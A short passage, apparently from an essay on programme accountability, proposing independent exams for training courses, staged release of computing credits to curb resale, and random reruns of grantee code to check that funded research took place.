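A training course could also have an exam that the school does not write or mark. Job records take months to arrive, but an exam would give a result on the last day. A school could get good results by recruiting students who already know the subject, so students should take a similar exam at the start. Employers may still not value what the exam measures, so the earnings records are still worth keeping.

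For computing credits, an agency could release a tenth of the allocation first and the rest after the user submits a short report on how they used it. This would limit the loss from resale, though it would not stop a determined reseller. It would also give users who had asked for far too much a chance to return some.

Research grants need the most tolerance of failure, because researchers would propose only safe experiments if agencies paid only for those that worked. Agencies can instead check whether the work took place. They could require every grantee to keep the code and data, then pay an outside researcher to rerun one project in twenty, chosen at random. A rerun would not show whether a failed idea was worth trying.
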